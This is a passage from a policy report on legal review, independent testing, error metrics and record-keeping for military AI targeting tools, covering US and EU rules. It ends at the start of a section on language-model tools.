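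Buchan notes that a majority of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, thought that advice from a legal adviser at the relevant level of command could suffice in place of a formal review. That may be reasonable for a simple cyber tool built for one operation, but it is poorly suited to a machine-learning system, because the adviser would have to judge, possibly within minutes, test results that nobody in the cell has seen.

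In a study the ICRC commissioned and published in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the researcher Arthur Holland Michel found that a complex tool can merge several steps of analysis into a single output. A person was once involved in each step, but the user of such a tool can only approve or reject a finished plan. A legal adviser who once questioned the image analyst, the intelligence officer and the weapons specialist may now have only one operator to question, who cannot explain how the software reached its result.

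### US Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers the development and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including armed platforms that people operate remotely or from on board. It excludes unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities.

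The directive sets requirements for testing, training and legal review but does not ban any particular weapon. Michael Horowitz, then the responsible Pentagon official, called the 2023 revision "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Some autonomous weapons must also pass an extra check, called senior review. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the system. Before fielding, the vice chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition must approve it. They must confirm, among other things, that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgment, that testing has been realistic and that lawyers have reviewed the system. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the legal review.

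All these officials belong to the Pentagon or the armed forces, so senior review is still internal. However, it includes people who do not run the programme and can block it.

Whether decision-support software gets that scrutiny depends on how the directive distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The category includes systems that cue targets to operators and prioritize selected targets, which is much of what a targeting tool does.

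The Pentagon could therefore treat such software as separate from any weapon system and so outside its scope. Rosen and Anderson-Samways read the directive this way. Or it could treat the software as part of a semi-autonomous weapon system, and the rules on testing, training and legal review would then apply. But semi-autonomous systems are exempt from senior review, so a tool whose recommendations a human approves would avoid that review either way.

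Automation could blur this distinction without any change to the wording. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks, which scatters before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the original approval allows the swarm to hunt the tanks one by one. Similarly, if an officer approves a list of 200 nominated targets with one click and never opens most of them, it is debatable whether the officer or the software selected the targets.

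CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes widening the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that directs munitions as well as the munitions themselves. The paper favors faster US adoption of autonomy, so the proposal is not motivated by caution. It says the directive on autonomous weapons would then cover any software agent "whose actions can lead to a kill." The proposed definition is narrower, because it still requires the agent to be capable of selecting and engaging targets without further human intervention. It would still exclude a tool that can only send its recommendations to a person for approval.

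In June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon an opportunity to settle the matter when he ordered it to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, the memorandum directed the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego warned against a revision that shortened testing, reduced safeguards or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

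The deadline passed on 3 September 2026, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated directive by early December. The version on its directives website dates from January 2023. Vincent's 2 December article, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), covers plans for a new command to lead the military's use of drones and other autonomous systems but does not mention a new directive. The Pentagon may have revised the text without publishing it. Under a law passed in 2023, it must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, so legislators may learn of a revision before the public does.

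### How independent military lawyers are

Military lawyers conduct many weapons reviews and give most of the advice on strikes. US law gives them some protection by barring Defense Department officers and employees from interfering with the lawyers' ability to give independent legal advice. This covers the judge advocates general, the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, when they advise the leaders of their services, and the judge advocates who advise commanders in the field.

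But the law protects military lawyers' advice better than their jobs. In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to replace the judge advocates general of all three services and dismissed the serving ones in the Army and the Air Force. He later said he wanted lawyers who gave sound constitutional advice and did not act as roadblocks.

No public evidence shows that the dismissals concerned AI or changed the outcome of any legal review. Ministers may also have legitimate reasons to replace senior officers. Still, the dismissals show that a defence secretary can remove the lawyers at the top of the system, and the officers below them know it. A lawyer about to tell a commander that a popular targeting tool needs six more weeks of testing might reasonably wonder whether that advice would count as a "roadblock". Any effect would be hard to detect, because advice that a lawyer softens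 or withholds leaves little trace.

Lawyers who review a new tool depend on test results from the programme office or the supplier, just as the lawyer in a targeting cell depends on what others provide. But the reviewers can have more power to stop a tool, because the US directive makes legal review a condition of fielding an autonomous weapon.

Sweden has broadened its review by using a standing delegation that includes medical and technical experts as well as lawyers, which reduces reliance on a single profession and chain of command. But the government still appoints its members. A state could go further by letting an outside body see completed reviews and check whether the force observed their conditions. Article 36 neither prevents nor requires this.

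### International political commitments

States have also made commitments about military AI that apply whether or not a tool counts as a weapon. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It covers "military AI capabilities" in general, so an endorsing state cannot exclude a targeting tool just because it only recommends targets.

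The declaration is not legally binding, and its wording gives states wide discretion. It calls on them to take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" to ensure lawful use, so a review is one option among several. Senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses, and forces should test systems, train users and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A state's "relevant defense personnel" should be able to audit methods, data sources and documentation. This commitment to keep records is useful, but the declaration does not provide for audits by anyone outside the defense establishment.

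The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in the same month. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 states endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", which affirms that humans remain responsible and accountable for the use of military AI. Support fell at the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, when 35 of the 85 states attending endorsed the final document. The United States and China did not endorse it.

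In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, which affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the secretary-general to collect states' views. The responses included the ICRC's recommendation on reviewing decision-support tools. A follow-up resolution in 2025 provided for informal exchanges among states in Geneva.

None of these initiatives gives an outside body the right to see a legal review, test a tool or find that a state has broken its commitments. States have accepted such checks for other military technologies. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit declared sites and take samples, and a member state can request a short-notice inspection of another. Targeting software would be harder to inspect than a chemical plant, because an army could change the model the day after the inspectors left. An outside verifier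 would need continuing access to version histories, test results and records of use, and few armed forces would readily give foreigners that access.

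## Independent testing before and after fielding

Lawyers who review a tool depend on test results, so it matters who ran the tests and what they measured. In an operational test, ordinary users use the system in realistic conditions. For a decision-support system, the test should show how often and in which conditions the output is wrong, and whether users notice.

### Why developers should not run the final test

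Developers should test their own tools first, because they can fix faults fastest. But a developer who checks a model against the same images every week and keeps whichever version scores best will gradually fit the model to those images, even without intending to cheat. The programme office, the ministry team that buys the tool, has reasons to be lenient because it has promised delivery by a certain date and may lose its budget if the tool fails. A separate tester can use cases the developer has never seen, choose difficult conditions, and report a failure without endangering their own project.

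In 1983, the US Congress set up such a tester inside the Pentagon, the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Before that, according to the watchdog group POGO, troops had received inadequately tested weapons, such as the M16 rifle, that failed in combat. Congress added live-fire testing to the office's duties in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle, according to Defense News in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

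### How often a flag is right

Testers compare each output with the ground truth and count four results: true positives (targets the tool flagged), false positives (others it flagged), false negatives (targets it missed) and true negatives (others it left alone). Three measures follow from these counts:

- Precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives). This is the share of flags that are right.
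- Recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives). This is the share of real targets that the tool finds.
- False-positive rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives). This is the share of everyone else whom the tool wrongly flags.

Suppose an intelligence agency runs a tool on 1,000,000 people, of whom 10,000 are real targets. The tool finds 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

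| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Everyone else | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| Total | 18,900 | 981,100 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 9,000 ÷ 18,900, or about 48%, so more than half of the people flagged are not targets. The tool still classifies 98.9% of the whole population correctly. A supplier could truthfully advertise that figure, even though a tool that never flagged anyone would be correct for 99%.

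The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of real targets in the population. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then:

Precision = *rb* ÷ (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

If half the people in a test are targets, the same tool will have a precision of 98.9%. A precision figure therefore means little unless the test had about the same share of targets as the place where the force will use the tool. The hypothetical launcher-finding tool in the legal review found 92% of launchers and wrongly flagged 4% of other vehicles. In a province where one vehicle in 1,000 is a launcher, and the other vehicles resemble those in the test, only about one flag in 44 would be correct.

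A second check can help a great deal if its errors are unrelated to the first tool's. If the agency ran another tool with the same error rates on the 18,900 flagged people, it would be left with 8,100 targets and 99 others, a precision of 98.8%, but recall would fall from 90% to 81%. If both tools draw on the same phone records, however, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and much of the gain will disappear.

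Small tests cannot rule out error rates that matter at this scale. By a common rule of thumb, if something never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ *n* (with 95% confidence). A tool that flagged none of 300 innocent people in a test could therefore have a false-positive rate of 1%, the rate that produced 9,900 wrong flags in the example.

All these measures need a ground truth. On a test range, engineers know where the launchers are because they parked them there. For a tool that looks for couriers or militants, testers usually rely on earlier analysts' labels, and if those analysts were wrong about someone, the test will count the tool as correct when it repeats their mistake.

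### Confidence scores and unfamiliar data

Many tools attach a confidence score to each output. A tool is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the outputs it scores at 80% are correct. Commanders who set a confidence threshold for nominating targets rely on good calibration, since a threshold of 90% offers little protection if outputs with that score are right only 70% of the time.

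To measure calibration, testers sort outputs into groups with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the share that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

Expected calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵢ ÷ *N*) × |share right in group *i* − average score in group *i*|

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of outputs in a group and *N* is the total. Suppose 200 outputs scored 90% and 140 of them were right, while 300 scored 60% and 180 were right. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the calibration error is 0.4 × 20, or 8 points. This average hides the tool's overconfidence in its high-scoring outputs, which a commander is most likely to trust. Good calibration is also not enough by itself, because a tool that gave every person in the earlier example a score of 1% would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone find a target.

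Tests on familiar data can overstate all of these measures. If a developer splits a set of satellite images at random, pictures of the same truck on the same road may end up in both the training set and the test set. A stricter test uses images from whole provinces, seasons or types of sensor that were kept out of training, with results reported separately for each. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, notes that a test set should be large enough to give statistically meaningful results and should represent the data as a whole. A representative test set is hard to assemble in advance for a war, because the enemy may adopt disguises that no existing image shows.

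### Testing the operator with the tool

The operator is part of the system in use, so testers also need to measure how people perform with the tool. The most useful comparison tests people alone, the tool alone, and people using the tool, all on the same cases and at the pace the force expects in operations. An overall score can hide specific failures. In Skitka's flight simulations, participants with an automated aid did better overall but still followed most of its wrong instructions.

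Testers can measure that weakness by planting errors:

- Catch rate = wrong recommendations rejected ÷ wrong recommendations shown.
- False-rejection rate = correct recommendations rejected ÷ correct recommendations shown.

Suppose operators see 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. They reject 40 of the wrong ones and 45 of the 900 correct ones, so their catch rate is 40% and their false-rejection rate is 5%. Of the 915 recommendations they accept, 93.4% are correct, compared with 90% of the original 1,000. Their approval is useful, but calling it a guarantee would be misleading. Figures from an exercise may also overstate how well operators will catch errors in service, because people tend to watch an unreliable tool more closely, and a tool that is wrong one time in ten in an exercise may be wrong one time in 50 in service.

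DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) argues that the spread of AI makes it "more critical than ever" to assess the usability of military systems and their operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, and that surveys are often the only way to do so. But surveys measure overtrust poorly, since people who rely too much on a tool often don't know it. Tests with planted errors avoid this problem because they don't depend on operators' self-assessments.

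Testers often have no single right answer to score a prescriptive tool against, but they can ask several experienced officers to rank the options without telling them which one the software chose. If the officers disagree, the test can show only that the recommendation was reasonable.

### The Pentagon's test office after the 2025 cuts

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. At the time, 106 of the 126 posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). In his memo, Hegseth described the functions to be cut as redundant or not required by law, and projected savings of $300 million a year.

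GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (30 June 2026) shows that authorised posts had recovered to 45 by January 2026, about 36% of the original number. The cyber assessment programme went from ten posts to five and back to nine, while the group covering land warfare went from 19 to four and then only to five. The reorganisation also abolished the directorate that dealt with emerging technologies, as Military Times reported in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

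DOT&E oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025. Some of that drop reflects programmes that had finished testing, merged or ended, rather than a loss of scrutiny. But the remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They also said the cuts made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, though GAO did not identify a case of this. A contractor runs the main store of test data, so a halt to work on a support contract also disrupted the office's access to the data for about two months.

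Programmes on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition receive especially little scrutiny. DOT&E received $10.6 million in 2024 to expand its oversight of them, but by February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110. Its staff told GAO that the armed services might use the route to avoid tests that the law otherwise requires. GAO made no formal recommendations, but asked whether Congress should add oversight of these programmes to DOT&E's legal duties.

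Hegseth has defended faster fielding by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Soldiers who wait two years for a tested tool may die for lack of it, and early use can expose faults that no test range would. But it is hard to judge whether the trade is worthwhile unless someone measures the tools' faults, and the same policy cut the staff who would measure them.

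The public can also see less of the office's work now. On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to its annual reports from the past 25 years. The Pentagon said this would strengthen operational security. POGO says it appears to break federal law, which requires the office to give Congress an unclassified annual report and requires the Pentagon to post such reports online. The files were still online in mid-August for anyone who knew their addresses. In a letter that month, released by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), two members of Congress complained that the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify the reorganisation.

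The office is separate from the developers, the programme offices and the services that want the weapons, and it reports to Congress. But these events show that it is not independent of the defence secretary, who can remove most of its staff.

It is also unclear how much of its work covers decision-support software. The 2025 annual report has no entry for the Maven Smart System among its department-wide or Army programmes. Other offices may have tested Maven, perhaps in classified work, but legislators would not find an independent error rate for it in the report. Pentagon leaders have since ordered that Maven become a formal programme of record, as Vincent notes. This may bring it closer to the usual testing requirements.

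### The responsible-AI office

A much smaller team, the Responsible AI Division, handles the Pentagon's policy on trustworthy AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) describes the division as having two tasks that can conflict: to build trust through rigorous testing and monitoring, and to reduce policy barriers so that the department adopts AI faster. The division's parent office has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering since August 2025. Before that, it reported directly to the deputy secretary.

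By February 2026, the division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. Officials had by then counted 378 uses of AI across the department. They told GAO that there were probably more, and that the division was unlikely to fill its vacancies during a restructuring, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The services and agencies do most of the testing, and the division was never meant to test every system, but three people can give them little help.

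The council where those services and agencies discuss responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter. GAO recommended that the department write one and address the staffing shortage. The department agreed to both.

### What the software acquisition rules require

Understaffed offices matter less if the rules specify exactly what programme managers should test. Lugo and Davis (2026) examined this in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* by taking an imaginary targeting tool through the planning stage of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's standard route for buying software. The tool combined imagery, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. For comparison, they took a conventional flight-planning program through the same process.

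They rated the guidance "explicit" if it gave a direct requirement or trigger, "partial" if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" if there was none.

| Concern | Rating for the targeting tool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance and rights | Partial | No minimum standard for the origin and labelling of training data |
| Testing | Explicit | The AI-specific guidance is in supplementary documents |
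| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required link from each release to its data and model |
| Lifecycle management | Partial | Triggers for retraining are only partly specified |
| Human oversight | Partial | No dedicated review gate or standard criteria |

Human oversight is rated partial because the Pentagon's policies discuss accountability and intended use at some length, but the pathway does not require a programme to demonstrate either before it proceeds. A manager could write that a human will make every decision without stating how many recommendations that person must handle in an hour, or what share of planted errors they must catch.

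Even the explicit rating for testing depends on programme staff finding the supplementary guidance. Staff who miss it may test the tool like ordinary software, checking that the same input gives the expected output, and never measure how its performance varies with terrain or weather.

The study is limited because one analyst assigned the ratings, the programme was invented, and the exercise stopped before development began. The study shows what the documents call for, and a conscientious programme office may do considerably more.

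### Britain and NATO

Britain's Ministry of Defence put its requirements for AI into a single rulebook, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers military AI generally, not only weapons. Defence organisations must appoint senior officers for responsible AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks and gather evidence that a system is dependable from planning through to use. These instructions are more complete than the scattered American guidance. But the people who vouch for a system's dependability work for the ministry, and JSP 936 does not create a separate test office required to report to Parliament.

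NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, including reliability and traceability. In 2022 it set up a Data and AI Review Board and asked it to develop a certification standard. Its revised 2024 strategy called for a shared network for testing AI. NATO has a direct interest in the results because it bought its own version of Maven in 2025. However, these initiatives do not give it the power to inspect or fail a member's national targeting tool.

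### Why a test result expires

A test result applies to one combination of model, data, settings and users, so changes that call for a new legal review usually call for a new test too. Even if the software stays the same, the result can become misleading if conditions change, for example when snow covers the roads.

In tools that use language models, changing the prompt, the written instruction that the software gives the model, can also change the results. The same model will usually flag more objects when instructed to list every possible launcher than when instructed to list probable launchers. A model may also answer the same question differently on different days, so testers need to repeat each question many times and report how much the answers vary.

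Continuous testing begins with a fixed set of cases that the tester hides from the developer and runs on every new version. If a new version does worse, the force can keep the old one. The tester must also add new cases from the field, because a fixed set cannot show when conditions have changed. Planted errors in normal work can show whether operators are still checking, provided the software removes those cases before anyone acts on them. Audits of real past decisions can add evidence that prepared tests lack.

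The number of flags testers check determines how small a change in the error rate they can detect. Suppose a tool's share of wrong flags doubles from 4% to 8%. In a weekly sample of 50 flags, testers would expect four errors instead of two, which could easily be chance. In a weekly sample of 500, they would expect 40 instead of 20, which would be hard to attribute to chance. If each check took ten minutes, checking 500 flags would take about 83 hours a week, which is full-time work for roughly two people on a single tool.

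Practice varies within the Pentagon. GAO surveyed ten defence organisations, each of which described one use of AI. Seven said they would continuously monitor the AI's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether they would. The sample is too small to represent the department. GAO has also recommended that the Pentagon revise its testing policies to involve testers in acquisition strategies, test in repeated rounds and seek continuing feedback from users.

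DOT&E's annual report also favours testing throughout a system's life, and says the department should "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the traditional separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Sharing data between these stages would save time and could expose faults earlier. But an operational tester who relies on the contractor's choice of cases will miss faults that those cases don't cover. A reasonable compromise would let everyone share the data but leave the independent tester to choose the final cases and see the raw results.

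Someone must also have the authority to act on a bad result. A force can decide in advance to suspend a tool if, for example, its precision falls below 80% in two successive weekly samples, and name an official outside the programme office to enforce that rule. Without such a rule, the tester can only warn the people who promised to deliver the tool, while operators keep using it.

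## Records that let a decision be reconstructed

Tests measure how a tool performs across many prepared cases, but to find out why one strike or intelligence report went wrong, a reviewer has to reconstruct what the software produced, what the people involved saw, and what they did next. The system's log can supply much of this evidence, but someone has to write down the rest, such as legal advice given over the phone.

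### What the file for one strike needs

Suppose the hypothetical launcher-finding tool nominates a long vehicle beside a farmhouse, and a missile destroys it. The vehicle was a water tanker, and three days later a local hospital reports that four members of a family died. The table lists the entries in the file for this strike in chronological order.

| Entry | In this file | What a reviewer could not answer without it |
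|---|---|---|
| Source data and its age | Satellite image from 06:10, which the tool analysed at 08:45 | Could the scene have changed before anyone looked? |
| Model and software version | Version 4.2, nine days old; the legal review covered 4.1 | Had anyone approved the version in use? |
| Settings or prompt | Nomination threshold of 70%; it was 90% until two days earlier | Would the tool have nominated the vehicle under the old setting? |
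| Output and confidence | "Mobile launcher", 74% | Did the tool make the mistake, or did someone misreport its output? |
| Alternatives shown | The tool scored "water tanker" at 21%, but the screen showed only the top label | Could the operator have known that a tanker was a possibility? |
| What the operator opened, and for how long | The satellite image, for 40 seconds; the operator never opened the drone clip | Did the operator look at anything from outside the tool? |
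| Edits and overrides | The operator changed "possible launcher" to "launcher" on the nomination form | Who removed the doubt? |
| Legal advice | 09:20: lawful if a second source confirms the launcher | Did the lawyer agree, object or set a condition? |
| Approval | 09:31: the commander approves, citing a report of radio signals as the second source | Who decided, and on what evidence? |
| Action | 09:52: one missile hits the vehicle | Did the strike match what the commander approved? |
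| Result | 10:30: an overhead image shows a destroyed vehicle; investigators later add the hospital report and a site visit | Was the output right, and whom did the strike harm? |

The tool's mistake was ordinary, since a well-calibrated tool is wrong about a quarter of the time when it gives a score of 74%. But several people helped turn it into a strike. The commander had lowered the threshold, and under the old one the tool would not have nominated the vehicle. The screen's designers had left out the score for a tanker. The lawyer set a sensible condition after reading a form that no longer contained any sign of doubt. A reviewer would also want to check whether the radio signals report placed a transmitter at the farm or only somewhere in the district.

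If the file lacked the settings and the alternatives, it would mainly show that an operator looked at a picture for 40 seconds and misjudged it. The operator would probably take the blame, and the screen and the threshold would stay the same.

Reviewers may also want to rerun the software. A tester who has both versions can run 4.1 on the same image. If it scores the vehicle at 52%, the update probably contributed to the error, and if it scores the vehicle at 75%, the fault predates the update. This test requires someone to have kept the model itself, not just its version number. The satellite image must be kept too, because a link to it is useless if the archive overwrites old images after 90 days.

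The entries come from several systems, whose clocks need to agree. If the drone system's clock runs 15 minutes slow, a clip that arrived at 09:40, after the commander's approval, will carry the time 09:25. A reviewer would wrongly conclude that the commander could have watched it before giving approval.

A file like this exists only when the tool has flagged something. To draw a fair sample, auditors also need records of the images in which it flagged nothing, so that they can study the launchers it missed, and of the recommendations operators refused, so that they can study the operators' decisions.

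In intelligence work, the action may be a report to another agency. The file should list every recipient so that the agency that sent the report can send them any correction. If an analyst discovers in June that a phone's suspicious history belonged to its previous owner, the agency has to know who received the current owner's name in March.

### The EU AI Act as a yardstick

The European Union's AI Act exempts armed forces' targeting software, but it shows what legislators thought reasonable for civilian systems that can do serious harm. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text as legislators changed it in July 2026. Five provisions deal with records of high-risk systems:

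| Provision | Duty |
|---|---|
| Article 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 18 | The provider (usually the developer) must keep the technical documentation for ten years after release |
| Articles 19 and 26(6) | The provider and the user organisation must each keep the logs they control for at least six months |
| Article 21 | The provider must give the authorities access to logs it controls when they make a reasoned request |

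For most systems, Article 12 says what the log is for, such as detecting risks, but does not specify exactly what it must contain. It is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

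That minimum would cover perhaps half of the entries in the target file. It would leave out what else was on the screen, how long anyone looked at it and what a lawyer advised. Six months is also short for a strike, because relatives may need longer just to find out which country's aircraft was involved.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as remote identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

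### Records law in the United States

The Federal Records Act requires US agencies, including the Pentagon, to keep adequate documentation of their decisions. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* of 21 August 2026, an AI output can become a federal record if, for instance, officials rely on it in a decision or circulate it to others, but using an AI platform does not by itself create one.

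By that test, the launcher nomination in the example would almost certainly be a record, because the commander relied on it. Other parts of the file have weaker protection. The National Archives says that query results an agency never acts on are probably not records. An agency could apply this to recommendations its operators refused, and then delete them without permission. A log of employees' actions becomes a record if the agency captures it for an investigation, but not merely because the system retains it. A commercial AI product is a record only if the agency or its contractor has significantly modified it, so this law might not preserve the model behind a disputed output.

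Agencies may also destroy "transitory" records, those needed for less than 180 days and not for legal or financial obligations, as soon as they have no more use for them. They may destroy "intermediary" records once they have used them to create a later record. If an agency treated the tool's raw output as intermediary, it could keep the nomination form marked "launcher" and lawfully delete the output that gave a 21% chance of a tanker. The guidance discusses office tasks such as research, drafting and meeting notes, so whether it applies to targeting is open to argument.

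The US Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection* (2025) is stricter, telling the owners of AI systems to capture every aspect of a user's interaction, including inputs, outputs, successive attempts and feedback. It warns that people could use AI to evade record-keeping on a large scale. But the memorandum is ambiguous about what owners must keep. One passage says they must retain all user interactions as official records, while another tells them to work out which elements qualify.

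The Army's memorandum applies to its commands generally and does not mention targeting. It does not require them to record the model version, the alternatives displayed or how long the operator spent looking at the screen. Leonel Garciga, the chief information officer who signed it, described the policy to Breaking Defense (2025) in an interview about adopting off-the-shelf language models, which had saved soldiers hundreds of hours of paperwork. The US Army's *Business System Application Layer Audit Log Policy* (2025) does require detailed logs, but it covers business software and is meant to help investigators trace security incidents. Such logs may show who signed in and when, but not what recommendation they saw.

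### Intelligence rules and the missing military rule

For US intelligence agencies, a law that took effect in December 2023 gave the director of national intelligence a year to set policies on AI. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, a website that explains legislation, the policies must include minimum rules on audit documentation, provide ways to track which systems a change to a model affects, and cover the documentation of tools from outside suppliers. These requirements are useful, but the law lets the director decide how detailed the documentation must be. The director's office signed a general directive on AI, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in January 2025.

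In December 2024, the same office issued a standard on how analysts must cite public and commercial data, including AI-powered services, Federal News Network reported. A citation identifies the service an analyst used but does not preserve what it returned that day, so a later reader cannot check the original answer if the service would now give a different one.

No public rule, in the United States or elsewhere, appears to specifically require an armed force to log what a targeting tool recommended, what else it displayed and what the operator examined. The public text of the White House's June 2026 memorandum contains no such requirement. The memorandum ordered a governance policy for AI in national-security systems, with reporting requirements, and a classified annex, both within 90 days. Either could include a logging rule. Individual programmes may keep excellent logs anyway, but outsiders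 cannot know which ones do, and a commander could switch the logging off without breaking any published rule.

Annett and Giordano (2025) work at the Pentagon's National Defense University but write in a personal capacity. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, they propose that military AI systems feed a continuous archive of how the system functioned, the sequence of decisions and what operators entered. The archive would be used for legal review and to draw tactical lessons. They concede that keeping humans involved at each level would take some time but argue that it allows for better judgment.

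### Making later changes visible

After a strike goes wrong, someone may be tempted to alter the record to make the decision look better. Cryptography can make such changes detectable. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes. Changing a single letter produces a completely different fingerprint, and finding a second record with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.

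In a tamper-evident log, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here *r*(i) is the record at position *i*, *h*(i) is its fingerprint and *H* is the hash function. Suppose the operator's edit is record 7 of the 11 in the target file, and someone later changes "launcher" back to "possible launcher" to make the operator look more careful. This changes the fingerprint of record 7, which is an input to the fingerprint of record 8, and so on through record 11. The final fingerprint then no longer matches the original.

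But a person who controls the whole log can alter record 7 and recompute all the later fingerprints. The force therefore has to deposit the latest fingerprint regularly with someone it does not control, such as an inspectorate. If it does this every hour, any later change to an entry covered by a deposit will be detectable. Entries made since the last deposit can still be rewritten undetected, so a shorter interval is better. The inspectorate learns nothing secret from the fingerprint, which is 32 bytes of random-looking data.

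Checking an early entry in a long chain is laborious because the reviewer must recompute every step after it. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software fingerprints each record, combines the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprints each pair, and repeats until one fingerprint is left at the top. Each round halves the number of fingerprints, so a million records need about 20 rounds. To prove that a record belongs to the set, the force supplies the record and the 20 fingerprints it was combined with on the way to the top. The reviewer recombines them and compares the result with the top fingerprint on deposit. The proof takes up about 640 bytes, and the reviewer need not see any other records. Web browsers already rely on public logs built this way to help detect fraudulent website certificates.

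Agencies can use similar methods to fix a rule in advance while keeping it secret. Kroll, Huey and colleagues proposed this for government decisions in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), where they argued that publishing a program's source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to hold its users to account. Instead, the agency makes a cryptographic commitment:

c = H(k, rule)

The agency picks a long random number, *k*, computes a fingerprint, *c*, of *k* and the rule together, and gives only *c* to an inspectorate. Suppose the rule is a nomination threshold of 90%. If the fingerprint covered only the rule, anyone could work out the threshold by fingerprinting all 100 whole percentages and seeing which one matched. If the agency hands over *c* in March, it can reveal the rule and *k* in September, and the inspectorate can recompute *c* to check them. An agency that had committed to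 70% could not find a value of *k* that gave the same *c* for 90%.

The inspectorate must still check that the agency applied the rule in each case. If its staff are allowed to see the rule and the inputs, they can run the rule again. Otherwise, the agency can use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Kroll and colleagues describe how such proofs could show that a decision followed from a committed rule. The proofs work best for short, exact rules. For a large neural network, they take far more computing than running the network, so using an inspector with a security clearance will usually be cheaper.

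### False and missing entries

None of these methods proves that an entry was true when someone made it. If the commander's staff enter a radio report from the wrong village as the second source, the log will preserve that error. The operator may have been on the phone for 30 of the 40 seconds that the satellite image was open. A commitment can show that an agency kept to its threshold, but not whether that threshold was reckless.

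A fingerprint also cannot reveal an entry that nobody made. For example, an officer may read a recommendation aloud to a colleague, or photograph the screen and discuss it in a chat group. Numbering the records consecutively helps expose deletions, but not conversations that never entered the system.

Reviewers can find some gaps by comparing the log with records that other people keep. If the air force's inventory records show that a unit released 212 weapons in a month and the unit's log contains 205 approvals, reviewers can ask about the other seven. This check works only when the two sets of records are separate, because if the approval system also generates the weapons count, both will omit the same strikes.

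### When the tool is a language model

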